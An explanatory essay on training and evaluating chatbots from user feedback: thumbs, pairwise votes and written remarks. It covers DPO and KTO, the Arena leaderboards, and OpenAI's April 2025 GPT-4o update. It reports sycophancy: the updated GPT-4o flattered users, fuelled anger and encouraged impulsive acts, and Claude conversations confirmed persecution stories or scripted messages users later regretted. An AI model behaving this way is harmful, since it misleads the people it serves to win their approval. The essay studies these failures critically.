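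Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story about persecution or scripting every message to a romantic partner. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

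This doesn't prove that users prefer being misled, because the risky conversations were concentrated in personal topics such as relationships, and people may click thumbs-up more often after personal conversations of any kind. Comparing risky and ordinary conversations about the same topic would help separate the two explanations. But the finding shows that a developer can't rely on thumbs-down to reveal this kind of harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me", and a thumb clicked when the draft appeared couldn't have recorded that regret.

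### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure involving thumbs began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

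OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two explanations, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI scores a model's responses during training with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

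Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI reported only the overall result of this user trial, so we don't know whether the side-by-side preferences were as favourable as the thumbs. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off and were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update.

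The evidence doesn't establish that the thumbs format caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. Pairwise votes can reward agreement too, since people often choose sycophantic chatbots over franker ones, so training on side-by-side votes from the same users might have had a similar result. OpenAI seems to have lacked a specific yes-or-no question for someone other than the user to answer, such as "Does this response praise the user's plan without giving a reason?" Answers to such a question could have quantified the testers' unease.

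OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems with behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. That last change is the hardest, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show whether the user will still be satisfied a month later.

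### How votes and thumbs train a model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a chatbot on comparisons without the separate reward model that InstructGPT needed. For each prompt, it takes the response a rater chose (w) and the one the rater rejected (l), and minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the copy. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63.

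If both responses become twice as likely, the loss doesn't change. As in any comparison, the rater's strictness has no effect, but information about whether either response was acceptable is also lost. The model can even reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

Thumbs rarely come in pairs, because most users see one response to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed a method for such data in 2024, called KTO after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who argued that people judge gains and losses from a reference point. Each response needs only one label, desirable or undesirable. The model earns

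σ(β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − z]) for a desirable response y

σ(β × [z − log(π(y)/π₀(y))]) for an undesirable one

where z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the frozen copy. The model gains by making desirable responses more likely, and undesirable ones less likely, relative to that shift. A developer can also give the two labels different weights, which is useful when one kind of thumb is much more common.

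KTO doesn't correct for how strict a user is, because its reference point z isn't the user's threshold. If a strict user gives a thumbs-down to a decent response, KTO makes that response less likely. With enough users, differences in strictness should average out for any one kind of response, unless strict users tend to ask about different things. For instance, if lawyers are stricter than poets, KTO may train the model against decent legal responses only because lawyers rate more strictly.

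Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In *SimPO* (2024), however, Meng, Xia and Chen found that DPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate than KTO in all four of their set-ups. These comparisons mostly test the training formulas, because the researchers got most of their single labels by splitting preference pairs, calling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable. A rater had therefore seen both responses before either got its label. To find out whether thumbs are as useful as votes, researchers would have to collect both from similar users and train a model on each.

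### Do users notice things that models miss?

Users also give feedback in words, when they write "that's wrong" or explain what they wanted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of these remarks to improve models helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the remarks are useful, but that the usual way of measuring improvement fails to show this.

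The researchers took OpenAI's o3 model's responses to 500 hard prompts and had another model write four faulty versions of each, using a different type of fault each time, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. Each of the 2,000 faulty responses came with a simulated user remark explaining how to fix it. The researchers also collected 1,000 real remarks from public conversations, excluding those that reflected one user's taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. Two models then revised each response, once with the remark and once without.

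Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model rater for two question formats. For the yes-or-no question, it received the remark and one revised response, and rated whether the response addressed the remark. For the pairwise question, it received both revised responses without the remark, and selected the better one or a tie.

| Responses and reviser | Fixed without remark | Fixed with remark | Rater chose revision without remark | Rater chose revision with remark |
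|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted faults, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead.)

In three of the four rows, the revisions that fixed more faults lost the pairwise comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision made with the remark fixed the fault and the one made without it did not. With Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the rater chose the fixed response in 54.6% of these cases for planted faults and 34% for real conversations. The unfixed responses had more changes to style, which the rater seems to have liked.

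The raters had different information in the two formats, so this result doesn't establish that yes-or-no questions work better. The rater answering yes or no saw the remark, while the rater choosing between responses had to find the fault without it. The same pairwise question picked the sound response at least 96% of the time when the planted fault was the only difference between the two. A fairer test would show the remark in both formats.

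The results for real conversations are also uncertain. When people checked the yes-or-no verdicts, kappa was 0.81 for planted faults but 0.24 for real remarks, so some of the losing responses that were counted as fixed may still have had the fault.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried a remark saying only that the response was wrong, the closest they came to a thumbs-down. It raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by about 10 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by about 3. With 400 cases each, the first gain is probably real, but the second is within the margin of error. A bare "wrong" may therefore add little for a strong model that is already looking for faults. The models were revising a response in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn from training on such remarks.

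The paper's title is too strong, since Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the planted faults without any remark. Real remarks may contain more valuable information, because only users know what they meant, but the verdicts were least reliable in the cases that depend on what the user meant.

### Random assignment and self-selection

Real use shows things that experiments are too small or artificial to catch. A problem that affects one conversation in a thousand would probably not appear in a study of 400 conversations, like ABC-Eval. Crowdworkers also don't risk losing a real partner by sending a bad message. The GPT-4o update passed its trial with a small group of users, and its problems became clear only after the wider release.

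Users who vote or click aren't a random sample, and neither are the moments when they do. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people had started leaving feedback.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that ranks agents, chatbots that carry out long tasks with tools, without pairwise votes. It gives each user one randomly chosen model and doesn't reveal which. The score combines clicks on "approve" and "disapprove" with other signals, such as whether the user praises or complains about the work. Random assignment should spread strict users and difficult tasks evenly across models, so their effects mostly cancel. Nobody has to read two responses, which matters when a single task can run to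 hundreds of turns.

However, the users who click are not a random sample. A model that makes satisfied users more likely to give feedback could still gain an unfair lead, as in the example of the warmer chatbot. Arena had a related problem with its score for how well models respond to corrections, which at first counted only what happened after a user corrected the model. This gave a model that made more mistakes more chances to recover, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

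Developers can reduce self-selection by asking randomly chosen users for ratings instead of waiting for users to volunteer them. Arena comes close to this by turning 10% of ordinary conversations into comparisons. People can still skip the question, but developers know how many were asked and what their conversations were about, and can check whether those who skipped differ from those who answered.
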